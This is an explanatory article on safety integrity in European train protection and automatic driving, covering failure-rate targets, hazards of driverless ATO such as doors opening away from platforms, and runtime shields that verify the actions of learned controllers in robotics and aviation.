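An ETCS train would be just as vulnerable to this fault, because ETCS receives information about occupied track from outside. If the radio block centre uses positions reported by the trains instead, it doesn't need the track circuit, but it does need confirmation that each train is still complete. UNISIG says trains unexpectedly come apart about once in 14,300 hours for freight trains and once in 383,000 hours for passenger trains. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand freight trains, each running 5,000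 hours a year, would have about 350 separations a year. The lost wagons normally brake automatically when the air pipe breaks, but they then stand on track that the front of the train has left. UNISIG therefore requires the device that confirms a complete train to meet at least SIL 2, and the confirmed train length to meet SIL 4.

### Is the protection software correct?

Even with correct inputs and good brakes, train protection can fail if its software contains a mistake. On 18 March 2019, two trains without passengers collided at a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong while the metro operator, MTR, was testing a new signalling system on the Tsuen Wan line. The system did not use ETCS. It was designed to provide both train protection and ATO, and the fault was in the protection.

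The Hong Kong government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department found a programming error in the way the system switched between computers. The supplier introduced the error when it added a third computer to make the service more reliable, in case the main computer and its standby both failed. When the third computer took over during the test, it did not re-create the data that should have prevented two trains from using the crossover at once, so the system allowed both to enter.

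An error of this kind in a radio block centre would count towards the ETCS rate, unlike the slippery rails at Talerddig, because the rate covers systematic faults, such as programming errors, as well as random ones. On many ETCS lines, however, the interlocking keeps two trains from using a crossover at the same time, and UNISIG treats the interlocking as external to ETCS. The same error in the interlocking would put passengers in the same danger but would not count towards the rate.

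## What can go wrong while speed and distance stay within limits?

ATO can injure people without breaking any limit that ETCS supervises, for example by opening the doors where there is no platform or moving the train while passengers are boarding. Foreste and colleagues analysed such errors for R2DATO, a project of the EU's rail research partnership Europe's Rail, and completed the final version in December 2025.

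On the driverless trains studied, three software modules share the work. The driving module, developed from the ATO used at GoA2, controls traction and brakes and requests door opening. The processing module reacts to incidents in place of the driver and attendant, and the repository collects route and timetable data from the trackside. The designers want the driving module to remain at Basic Integrity so that it stays compatible with GoA2.

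### How the team set the failure rates

The team asked what would happen if each output of each function came when it should not, did not come at all, came too early or too late, or had the wrong value. They traced the effect from the function to its module and then to the whole train. In one of their examples, a traction request is too high, so the train could exceed the speed limit and derail, and several people could die.

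The severity of the accident determines the initial TFFR. The EU sets two targets for fatal accidents, and the team added 10⁻⁶ failures per hour for accidents with injuries but no deaths, and 10⁻⁵ for possible minor injuries.

Unlike excessive speed, most hazards needed an explicit risk estimate, because codes of practice usually assume a human driver and driverless metros run in an environment too different for comparison.

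In these estimates, how far a safety barrier relaxes the initial TFFR depends on its type.

| Type of barrier | Example | What determines the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | An interlock blocks traction while a door is open | The barrier's failure rate and the time between inspections |
| Human | Staff check that a train is empty before it goes to the depot | The task, the working conditions and the level of stress |
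| Physical | A train can roll away only on a slope | How often the condition is present |

A single barrier with a low safety rating can greatly reduce the safety integrity that a function needs. Suppose that an interlock fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which requires only SIL 1, and that staff inspect it every 200 hours. It is then out of action for 10⁻⁶ × 200/2 = 10⁻⁴ of the time, by the approximation used earlier for ETCS. With this interlock in place, a function whose failure could kill many people can be allowed to fail 10,000 times as often, at 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁹, so Basic Integrity is enough.

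The analysis applies only to GoA3 and GoA4, with ETCS in Full Supervision or On Sight mode. It excludes the perception system that watches the track, remote driving and cyberattacks. Foreste and colleagues started from the specified functions, so they could find only hazards that begin when one of those functions fails. They could not systematically find functions that the designers had forgotten, or operating procedures that are dangerous even when all the equipment works. They therefore want to combine their results with a search that starts from railway operations.

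Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method that begins with the system as a whole, using a diagram of who or what controls each part and which safety rules each controller must enforce. Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025) prepared such a diagram for GoA2 in *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems*, and point out that the hazard analysis can only be as good as the diagram.

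### Failure rates for the driving module

The table gives the final TFFR for all 14 functions of the driving module. The last column converts it into the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per year in a fleet of a thousand trains, each running 5,000 hours.

| Function | Final TFFR per hour | Level implied | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start door opening | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 | 0.005 |
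| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | 0.5 |
| Request the holding brake | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | 0.5 |
| Determine the module's own state | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | 0.5 |
| Check departure conditions | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | 1.7 |
| Calculate operating speed and acceleration | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 5 |
| Keep to the timetable and save energy | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 5 |
| Manage low adhesion | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity | 50 |
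| Supervise the service brake | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity | 50 |
| Control initial traction | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity | Over 500 |
| Stop at the exact location | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity | Over 500 |
| Acquire train data | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity | Over 500 |
| Determine the maximum speed | No safety impact | None | No limit |
| Detect the final stopping point | No safety impact | None | No limit |

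Half of the functions need a safety integrity level. Door opening has the strictest requirement, and ETCS speed and distance supervision does not cover it.

The two SIL 1 functions both concern the train's planned speed, and the team names ETCS as a barrier for both, so it is unclear why they need a rating when the maximum speed function doesn't. One possible reason is that 10⁻⁶ is the initial value for accidents with injuries only, such as passengers falling when a train brakes sharply.

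Some of the figures may also depend on barriers that do not exist yet. The team counted both existing and proposed barriers as reducing risk, and the published tables link barriers to functions but not to individual figures. The figure for accurate stopping is the most doubtful, because the only barrier linked to that function is a proposed check that the train is correctly aligned with the platform. Without this check, the figure might need to be much stricter than 10⁻⁴. For initial traction, an existing barrier stops a train from rolling back, but only a proposed one would detect excessive force.

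Door opening is different because its requirement is already set at the strictest initial value. The team evidently did not count on any barrier against its most dangerous failure, so a new barrier could only relax the requirement.

The processing module must also prevent the use of sand in certain places, and this function has a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is SIL 3. Sand improves grip, as the Talerddig collision showed, but too much of it can disturb points and track circuits. A sanding error can therefore damage the information ETCS needs to protect other trains, even if it does not affect the train's speed.

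### Doors that open away from a platform

Suppose a driverless train stops at a signal just before a station, and the driving module wrongly treats this as the station stop and requests that the doors open. The train control management system (TCMS) blocks the doors while the train is running and releases them only below about 3 km/h. Neither safeguard keeps the doors closed here, because the train is standing still. A passenger may step out and fall onto the track, possibly in front of another train. ETCS does not intervene, because the train is within its movement authority.

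Foreste and colleagues propose that ETCS check whether the train is aligned with the platform and block any doors not alongside it. Passengers at those doors would be told to move to another carriage. The published list contains no reply from the designers.

Europe's Rail's *ATO GoA3/4 Specifications review documentation* (2024) collects the requirements of X2Rail-4, the project that first wrote the GoA3 and GoA4 specification. They already include parts of this barrier. They require ETCS to send data about station platforms to TCMS, and TCMS to control the doors by combining signals from ETCS, the driving module, the processing module and the speed measurement. TCMS could therefore reject a door request if the ETCS data showed no platform at that location.

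How well this would work depends on the accuracy of the train's position. A kilometre after the last balise, the error can be up to 55 metres, about the length of two coaches. With a balise at the platform, it would be closer to 5 metres. ETCS could then reliably keep the doors closed on open track, but it still could not detect whether the last door was just past the end of the platform. That would take a more accurate sensor or platform equipment that communicates with the train.

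Doors that fail to open are also dangerous, because passengers may be unable to leave the train in an emergency. EU rules require each door to have an emergency opening device that passengers can use when the train is moving at less than 10 km/h. Any new safeguard against opening the doors away from a platform must leave this device working, because passengers could otherwise be trapped in a fire.

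### Movement while passengers are boarding

The train can move during boarding if the driving module fails to request the holding brake on a slope or applies traction too early. A passenger in the doorway could fall between the train and the platform.

Several safeguards protect against a missing brake request. When the train stops, TCMS, ETCS or both apply the holding brake automatically, and the brake control unit does the same when it detects zero speed. If the train still rolls, the roll-away protection in ETCS applies the brakes after a set distance. If that distance were 2 metres and the slope 10‰, the train would roll for about 6 seconds and reach just over 2 km/h before the brakes were applied, ignoring rolling resistance. The protection would stop the train long before it hit anything, but a passenger stepping off might already have fallen.

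TCMS provides the main barrier against early traction, an interlock between doors and traction. TCMS also releases the holding brake as soon as there is enough traction to move off, so without the interlock, a single wrong traction command could release the brake and start the train.

The interlock no longer protects people once the doors have closed. A passenger may have a strap caught in a door or have fallen into the gap beside the train. EU rules require doors that detect an obstacle to stop and then remain free or reopen. X2Rail-4 also called for sensors to monitor the gap on driverless trains. But under its requirements, TCMS closes a blocked door with increasing effort and forces it shut after a set number of attempts. If the obstacle detection misses someone, closing the door this way could make an injury worse.

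Traction control, holding brake requests and departure checks remain at SIL 2 despite all these barriers. One reason may be that the same hazard covers movement during coupling, when a worker may be standing between two vehicles. If all the doors are closed at that point, the interlock provides no protection.

The team assumed that the barriers are independent of ATO, but they may not be independent of each other. TCMS provides the interlock, one of the automatic holding brakes and the block on opening doors at speed, so one TCMS fault could disable several barriers. A safety case can multiply the credits for these barriers only if it shows that they do not fail together.

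### Excessive force in a freight train

A locomotive that pulls too hard when starting can break a coupling and split the train. A locomotive at the rear can also push too hard and force wagons off the rails, particularly on curves and where points lead to a diverging track. Both can happen at low speed and well within the movement authority.

A long freight train might have a locomotive at each end, each applying 150 kN of traction. If the train's weight is evenly distributed, there is almost no force at the middle coupling. If the driving module wrongly commands 300 kN from the rear locomotive and none from the front one, the total force is the same, so the train accelerates as before. But the rear locomotive now pushes on the wagons ahead of it with almost 300 kN, and the middle of the train is under 150 kN of compression. A system that measures only speed and distance cannot detect the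 difference.

Foreste and colleagues proposed that TCMS should monitor traction and react if there is too much or too little. The designers replied that every train with this ATO would also have ETCS, which can cut traction, and that ATO could adapt its driving to information about the freight. The safety team objected that cutting traction helps only if some system first detects that the force is excessive. Freight information sent to ATO is not a barrier, because it does not help when ATO is faulty. The same applies to the limits on electrodynamic braking in SUBSET-125, because ATO is responsible for observing them.

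Under a proposal from X2Rail-4's driving rules, TCMS would limit how much harder the rear locomotives may push than the front ones pull on curves and diverging points. In the example, this difference rises from zero to 300 kN, so a suitable limit would catch the error. UNISIG and the ERTMS Users Group are to study the proposal before anyone formally asks ERA to change the specifications. Until they adopt it, driverless freight trains have no agreed safeguard against this failure.

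### A burning train that loses traction

A train on fire in a tunnel has to keep going until it reaches a station or another place where passengers can get out, even though stopping is normally the safe response to a fault. If the driving module stops requesting traction, the train may stop in the tunnel. Passengers must then escape through smoke, possibly without staff to guide them. Neither ETCS nor an interlock can help, because they can only prevent or stop movement.

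Existing standards reduce the danger in other ways. EN 45545 covers fire-resistant materials, fire detection and measures to limit a fire's spread. EN 50553 requires passenger trains to be able to run for some time during a fire so that they can reach a safe area. But even with working motors, a train needs a traction command to move. Foreste and colleagues ask whether the driving module should therefore have a safety rating, or whether the processing module should take over traction during a fire, but the published analysis doesn't answer either question.

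Other protective measures could make the problem worse. X2Rail-4 required ETCS to brake a driverless train if it lost its connection with the processing module, because the train might then no longer be able to detect obstacles. A fire on board could cut that connection and so stop the train in the tunnel. The designers would have to decide whether hitting something is a greater risk than stopping there.

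On a train with a driver, a passenger alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge it within 10 seconds. The driver can override the braking to reach a safer place. A driverless train could forward the alarm to a control centre, but the radio link may not work everywhere. If the train then braked automatically because nobody answered, it could stop in a tunnel. The designers replied that TCMS would pass the alarm to the processing module, which would either report it to the trackside or react automatically, but they did not settle when it should do each. The safety team also asked whether the EU rules on passenger alarms could be amended, since those rules are written for trains with someone in the cab.

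Remote driving might provide another source of traction commands if it did not depend on the failed module. It would also need a reliable radio link in the tunnel. The analysis excluded remote driving.

### Can the driving module remain at Basic Integrity?

Foreste and colleagues could not conclude that Basic Integrity is suitable for the driving module. They did not find that every function needs a rating, or that a driverless train cannot be safe. They found that the current specification does not provide enough documented protection outside the module to justify leaving all of it unrated. They suggest three remedies, which the designers could combine:

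- document existing barriers that the specification does not mention;
- add new independent barriers, for example on the vehicle;
- have the processing module supervise dangerous outputs of the driving module.

The option that costs the least is to document existing barriers, where there are any. This might help with the holding brake, which several systems on a modern train already control. It is less promising for doors that open away from a platform, because the team lists the alignment check as a new barrier.

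New barriers in TCMS would have to work on many types of train, and new barriers in ETCS would change the system that operators wanted to leave alone. The barriers could still be relatively simple. For example, one against wrong door opening needs data on where the platform is and whether the train is standing at it, but no driving functions.

The processing module would supervise the driving module as ETCS supervises ATO. The driving module would make a request, and a module with a safety rating would check it before the train carried it out. X2Rail-4 already included some of the connections needed for this. It required TCMS to consider the processing module's signal when controlling the doors, and ETCS to apply full service braking when the processing module requests it. The processing module would need a high safety rating anyway, because its functions for monitoring failures and performing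 the driver's actions already have limits of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The more often the driving module makes mistakes, the stricter the supervision must be. Suppose the supervision of door opening met only SIL 2, with 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and a daily check found any failure. By the same approximation as before, the combined rate would meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour if the driving module sent a wrong door request at most once every 1,200 hours. But Basic Integrity does not establish such a rate. A cautious safety case would therefore assume frequent errors and require the supervision itself to meet 10⁻⁹, which is SIL 4.

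The processing module also needs reliable data for its decision. Both modules receive route data through the repository, so an error there could cause the driving module to make a wrong request and the processing module to approve it. The team therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for acquiring segment profiles and for matching stored data to the route. At GoA2, ETCS catches many of the driving mistakes caused by wrong segment profiles. If the same data determine where a driverless train may open its doors, they need much stronger protection.

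Supervision also works better against wrong commands than missing ones. The processing module can block a door request, but it cannot move a burning train when the driving system fails to command it. To do so, it would need its own way to command traction, and the designers would have to ensure that this second source of commands could not start a train at the wrong moment.

Some of these problems are several years old. X2Rail-4 identified hazards in version 0.3.0 of the specification, but did not assess barriers or set safety levels. According to Foreste and colleagues, its safety experts did little more than give the designers the list of hazards. Only some of the problems were solved before version 1.0.0, the version that Foreste and colleagues analysed. Although safety questions remained unanswered, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project's last report in the EU research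 database, states that X2Rail-4 reached its objectives, including those for ATO up to GoA4.

Foreste and colleagues recommend a joint task force of architects, designers and safety experts. Development has continued in the meantime, and Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) refers to version 1.1.0 of the specification and describes interim solutions for its gaps. The safety team plans to examine how later versions affect its results, but for now the failure rates in the table apply to a design that the demonstration projects have already begun to change.

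### How the driver covers these hazards at GoA2

At GoA2, the driver provides many of the missing barriers. The driver checks that boarding is complete before engaging ATO for departure. The driver can take over if a freight train jerks or pushes too hard, and drivers in the ARCC trials intervened when ATO used too much electrodynamic braking. In a fire, the driver can disengage ATO and drive manually to a safe place, so a failed driving module doesn't leave the train without traction commands.

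The driver is a better safeguard against ATO errors before an action than after it. If the railway leaves door opening to the driver, a wrong ATO request opens the doors only if the driver also makes a mistake. If ATO opens the doors automatically, the driver may not notice an error until the doors are already moving.

For ETCS, UNISIG assumed that drivers make one error in a thousand simple actions but miss one malfunction in ten, which gives a rough idea of the difference. The table applies both figures to the failure rates for driverless trains, assuming that those rates don't already allow for any protection by staff.

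| Function | Without a driver | Driver notices 9 errors in 10 | Driver prevents 999 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start door opening | 10⁻⁹ (SIL 4) | 10⁻⁸ (SIL 3) | 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) | 10⁻⁴ (Basic Integrity) |
| Check departure conditions | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ (Basic Integrity) |

Requiring the driver to approve each departure could therefore justify using an unrated departure check. On these figures, even a very reliable driver would not reduce the safety requirement for automatic door opening to Basic Integrity, so a railway that uses it at GoA2 also needs a technical barrier, such as a platform check in TCMS. The calculation is only a guide, because Foreste and colleagues did not analyse GoA2 and a real driver's reliability depends on the task.

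It may also fall as automation increases. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) conclude from a Swedish task analysis that GoA2 turns drivers into monitors and exposes them to more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill.

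## How do runtime shields for learned controllers work?

ETCS limits the effects of ATO's errors, so the safety case for ATO does not depend on how well the software drives. Engineers in robotics and aviation use a similar arrangement for controllers that have learned from data or practice. A runtime shield checks the controller's actions during operation and replaces those that would be unsafe.

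### Why verify the shield and not the controller?

Many learned controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the network converts measurements, such as speed and distance, into an action, and the training program calculates a numerical reward for the result. Over many attempts, the program adjusts the network's parameters to increase the reward. Researchers call the trained network a policy.

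A learned policy's braking decisions depend on thousands or millions of parameters with no individual meaning, so an engineer can't find the line that compares the speed with the limit and check it against a written requirement, as they could in ordinary braking software. A small change in the input can sometimes change the action completely, so a successful test is weak evidence about untested situations. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider it intractable to establish the safety of modern autonomous systems by testing alone. Retraining also changes the parameters, so earlier evidence may no longer apply. A policy that learns by trial and error may also have to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing.

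A shield is easier to verify than the controller because it does not have to drive well. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that verifying the shield does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify the shield again when they change the controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the controller itself is safe.

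The shield has to look further ahead than the next instant. A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the system can stay out of danger indefinitely. For a car at speed v and distance d from a wall, with maximum braking b, the condition is

v² ≤ 2bd

which is also the condition in the ETCS proof for a train that must stop. With braking of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) is in the safe set if it is at least 10 metres from the wall.

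### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture has three components, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) calls the high-performance controller, the high-assurance controller and the decision module. The high-performance controller can be a neural network. The high-assurance controller is simple enough to verify, and in a car it might do nothing but brake fully. At each step, the decision module checks whether the high-assurance controller could still keep the system safe after the action the high-performance controller proposes. If so, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the high-assurance controller takes over.

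The boundary for switching has to allow for the time between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of doing this, shrinking the set of recoverable states by the most the state can change in one step. Suppose the module checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel about 1 metre and reach 10.3 m/s, from which it needs 10.6 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch when the car is about 11.6 metres from the wall.

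Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the car is back inside the boundary, the car may alternate rapidly between full braking and acceleration, which is called chattering. A latched design avoids this by keeping the trusted controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a complete stop.

Fighter aircraft already use a latched system of this type, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 5,200 metres to under 2,400 metres in less than ten seconds before the system rolled the wings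 level and pulled up. The system's designers gave doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot priority over preventing collisions. One pilot had warned that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Simplex requires a model of how the system moves, a trusted controller and a set of states from which that controller can keep the system safe. With these, it guarantees that the system stays within that set whatever the learned controller proposes. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, just as ETCS cannot guarantee a stop when the brakes are weaker than it assumes. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², switching to the trusted controller 10 metres from the wall is too late, and the car hits the wall at about 16 km/h.

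Engineers do not always have to verify the trusted fallback controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks plans during operation instead. The system executes only plans that have passed a check, so the fallback controller can be a neural network too. If that controller fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

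### Shields built from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of actions, which a boundary on speed and distance cannot express. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build shields from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step".

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. A program constructs the shield in four steps:

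1. It translates the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states with an error state for any violation.
2. It combines this automaton with a second one that describes how the water level can change. The result has 602 states.
3. It treats the combination as a game in which the controller chooses the valve setting and an opponent chooses the least favourable flow that the description permits. It then finds every state from which the controller can avoid the error state for ever.
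4. In each of these winning states, it permits only valve settings that are certain to lead to another winning state.

The finished shield does not let the valve open when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since up to 3 litres could drain during the three seconds that a closed valve must stay closed.

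A preemptive shield acts before the controller, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the controller has chosen and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a finished controller that cannot take such a list as input.

The designers need the safety rules and a rough description of the environment, but not the exact probabilities or the energy use. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the description includes everything that can really happen, the system never breaks the rules, and the shield blocks an action only if, according to the description, it could lead to a violation. If water flows in faster than the description permits, the game enters a state that counts as won whatever happens next, so the shield no longer blocks anything. An engineer would have to add a separate response for this case, such as closing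 a main valve.

### Barrier functions and predictive filters

Switching from full acceleration to full braking is rough on passengers and machinery. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. *Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 overview of the theory, presents these functions as a way to combine safety with other control objectives.

Engineers first choose a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive throughout the safe set and negative outside it. They then permit an action u only if

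ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. If the proposal already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

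For the car, a suitable function is h = 2bd − v². The distance d falls at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, the car's acceleration. Therefore

ḣ = −2bv − 2vu = −2v(b + u)

With α(h) = kh, the condition for a moving car becomes

u ≤ kh / (2v) − b

The table gives the highest permitted acceleration for the car at 10 m/s, with k = 0.5 per second. The last column shows a Simplex switch for comparison, without the allowance for time between checks.

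| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m²/s²) | Barrier filter: highest acceleration (m/s²) | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 5, more than the car can achieve | No restriction |
| 30 | 200 | 0 | No restriction |
| 20 | 100 | −2.5 | No restriction |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | Full braking |

If the policy commands a constant speed 20 metres from the wall, the filter applies half the available braking. A larger k delays the correction and makes it sharper. With k = 2, the filter would not restrict the car at 20 metres.

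This method needs a model of the motion and a function h for which a permitted action exists everywhere in the safe set. A system that starts in the safe set then never leaves it. Finding h is the hard part. If weak brakes let h fall below zero in the example, the formula requires more than 5 m/s² of braking, which the car cannot deliver, so the filter also needs a fallback such as full braking. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to motion that deviates from the model. Engineers can also build the worst expected conditions into h. Setting b to 4 m/s² would protect the car on the wet road but make it slow down earlier on a dry one.

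At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action, obeys every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. If it finds none, it modifies the action until such a plan exists. This method doesn't need a formula for the safe set. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a version that uses a model learned from data and allows for the model's uncertainty. The designers must know the limits, a safe final state and a bound on the model's error. As long as the error stays within that bound, each plan leaves the system with a safe way to continue.

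Even small errors outside the assumed range can leave the filter without a valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a second calculation that always has a solution. It allows a temporary violation of the limits and steers the system back to states where the normal filter works.

### Deriving the shield from a proof

The methods above still require someone to show that the check in the software matches the mathematics. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer derive the check from the safety proof. They write equations for the motion and list the permitted actions, such as braking at any time and accelerating only if there is enough room to brake afterwards. They then use KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover used for the ETCS proof, to prove that every sequence of permitted actions is safe.

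A program generates two formulas from this proof for use during operation. The first, the controller monitor, tests whether a proposed action is among those proved safe. The second, the model monitor, tests whether the system's last movement matches the equations. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, its speed should fall by 0.5 m/s. If it falls by only 0.4 m/s, the model monitor reports that the proof no longer applies to the real car.

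The method needs an accurate description of the motion and a completed safety proof. While reality matches the model, the learned controller may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor, and the proof applies to it both during and after training. After a mismatch, the controller may choose any action, because the actions that pass the monitor are no longer known to be safe and another might work better. But this leaves a controller that was unreliable enough to need a shield without one in an unfamiliar situation. The model monitor also detects the weak brakes only after they have failed to slow the car as expected, when there may be too little room left to stop.

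*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by leaving some quantities in the proof unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on these quantities, such as how well the brakes work, and narrows them as measurements come in. Narrowing them requires no new proof, because the proof covers every value within the bounds. The proof holds only if the equations have the right form and the true values lie within the bounds. Noisy measurements can lead to a wrong bound, so engineers set a limit on the probability of this happening.

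### Experiments from 2017 to 2025

The early experiments used very simple worlds. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a small simulated car to drive round a block. With a shield, the car learned faster and never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. In a submarine video game, their shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen and did not change the score.

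Fulton and Platzer tested their method in 2018 on a car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using 12,848 starting positions.

| Outcome | Ordinary learning | With proof-derived monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10,492 | 0 |
| Loses the car ahead | 2,284 | 12,375 |
| Follows correctly | 72 | 473 |

The shielded car was safe but failed at its task from 96 per cent of the starting positions, because it braked too often. This was mostly due to the simple learning method, which did even worse without the monitors. When the simulation departed from the model by randomly moving the cars 2 units closer together in 5 per cent of steps, the shielded car crashed from 5 starting positions and the ordinary one from 10,561.

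By 2025, shielded policies could perform their tasks well. Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields on several tasks, including simulated trains. In their aircraft task, a plane has to avoid an intruder that might not be following the standard avoidance rules. In another task, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge across a river at night. They compared policies with an adaptive shield, a fixed shield that keeps its initial cautious assumptions, and no shield. The table gives averages over repeated runs, and a higher return means better performance.

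| Task | Shield | Return | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | None | 6.7 | 987 | 25 |
| Aircraft avoidance | Adaptive | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft avoidance | Fixed | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| River crossing | None | 3.9 | 326 | 0.7 |
| River crossing | Adaptive | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| River crossing | Fixed | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the aircraft task, the fixed shield reduced the return by a third because it had to treat every intruder as hostile and make drastic manoeuvres. The adaptive shield hardly reduced the return. In the river task, the fixed shield never learned where the bridge was, so the robot could not cross. Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the computing time during training.

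*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested safety filtering on a simulated car in two tasks from a standard benchmark. The car had to drive to a goal past four pillars in one task and circle as fast as possible inside a square wall in the other. A filter that simulated a safe stop after every proposed action prevented all violations in five runs of each task. The baselines were an ordinary learning algorithm that ended an attempt after each violation, and one that kept violations within a budget. The filtered policies performed at least as well as these baselines, and the safe-stop filter clearly improved performance in the circling task, probably because the car wasted less time on dangerous attempts.

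These results show that a shield need not reduce performance much. They are weaker evidence of real-world safety, because the researchers built or chose simulations that fitted their shields' assumptions. Zero crashes in such a simulation confirm that the method and software work, but not that a real aircraft or road would match the model.

### Safe sets in many dimensions

For the car and the wall, the safe set depends on only two quantities and can be written as one formula. When there is no formula, a computer can divide the possible states into a grid and check each cell. With 100 values per quantity, the grid has 10,000 cells for two quantities, a trillion for six and 10⁸⁰ for forty. Oh and colleagues consider this method practical up to about six quantities, but their benchmark has more than forty. Methods that scale better often find only a small part of the true safe set, so the shield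 blocks many harmless actions.

One approach is to check only the current state by simulating the fallback manoeuvre from there, as the F-16 system and the predictive filters do. The prediction becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts, so the approach works best for vehicles that can stop quickly.

Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate which states are safe. Oh and colleagues also tried this, and their learned filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter alongside the policy for systems with many dimensions. But with a learned filter, engineers again have to verify a neural network. The filter with no violations avoided this by simulating the learned fallback manoeuvre and allowing an action only if the car came to a stop.

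In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead prepare information about several trusted controllers in advance. During operation, the system uses this information to construct a safe region for the current conditions and can switch between these controllers. This gives the learned controller more freedom to act than a single region for all conditions would. In their tests with mobile robots, the system stayed safe even when they deliberately introduced faults.

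An expert can also replace much of the computation by supplying the formula. In Feng and colleagues' method, a theorem prover then checks it. Their shields required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. An experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. Writing a correct description of a complex system takes more skill than these proofs.

### Uncertain perception

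A shield can prevent a collision only if it knows where the obstacles are. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this as a major drawback of methods with formal guarantees, because they work with hand-selected quantities such as distance and speed, while many robots start from camera images. In the submarine experiment, the learned controller received only images of the screen, but the shield avoided this problem by reading the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's memory, which gave it perfect information that no real vehicle has.

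If a sensor overestimates the car's distance from the wall by 2 metres, the shield starts full braking 8 metres away instead of 10. The car then hits the wall at about 16 km/h, the same speed as with the weak brakes. Engineers can add 2 metres to the safety margin if they know the error is never larger. For random measurement noise, Feng and colleagues combine many readings into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Neither solution helps if the sensor does not detect the wall.

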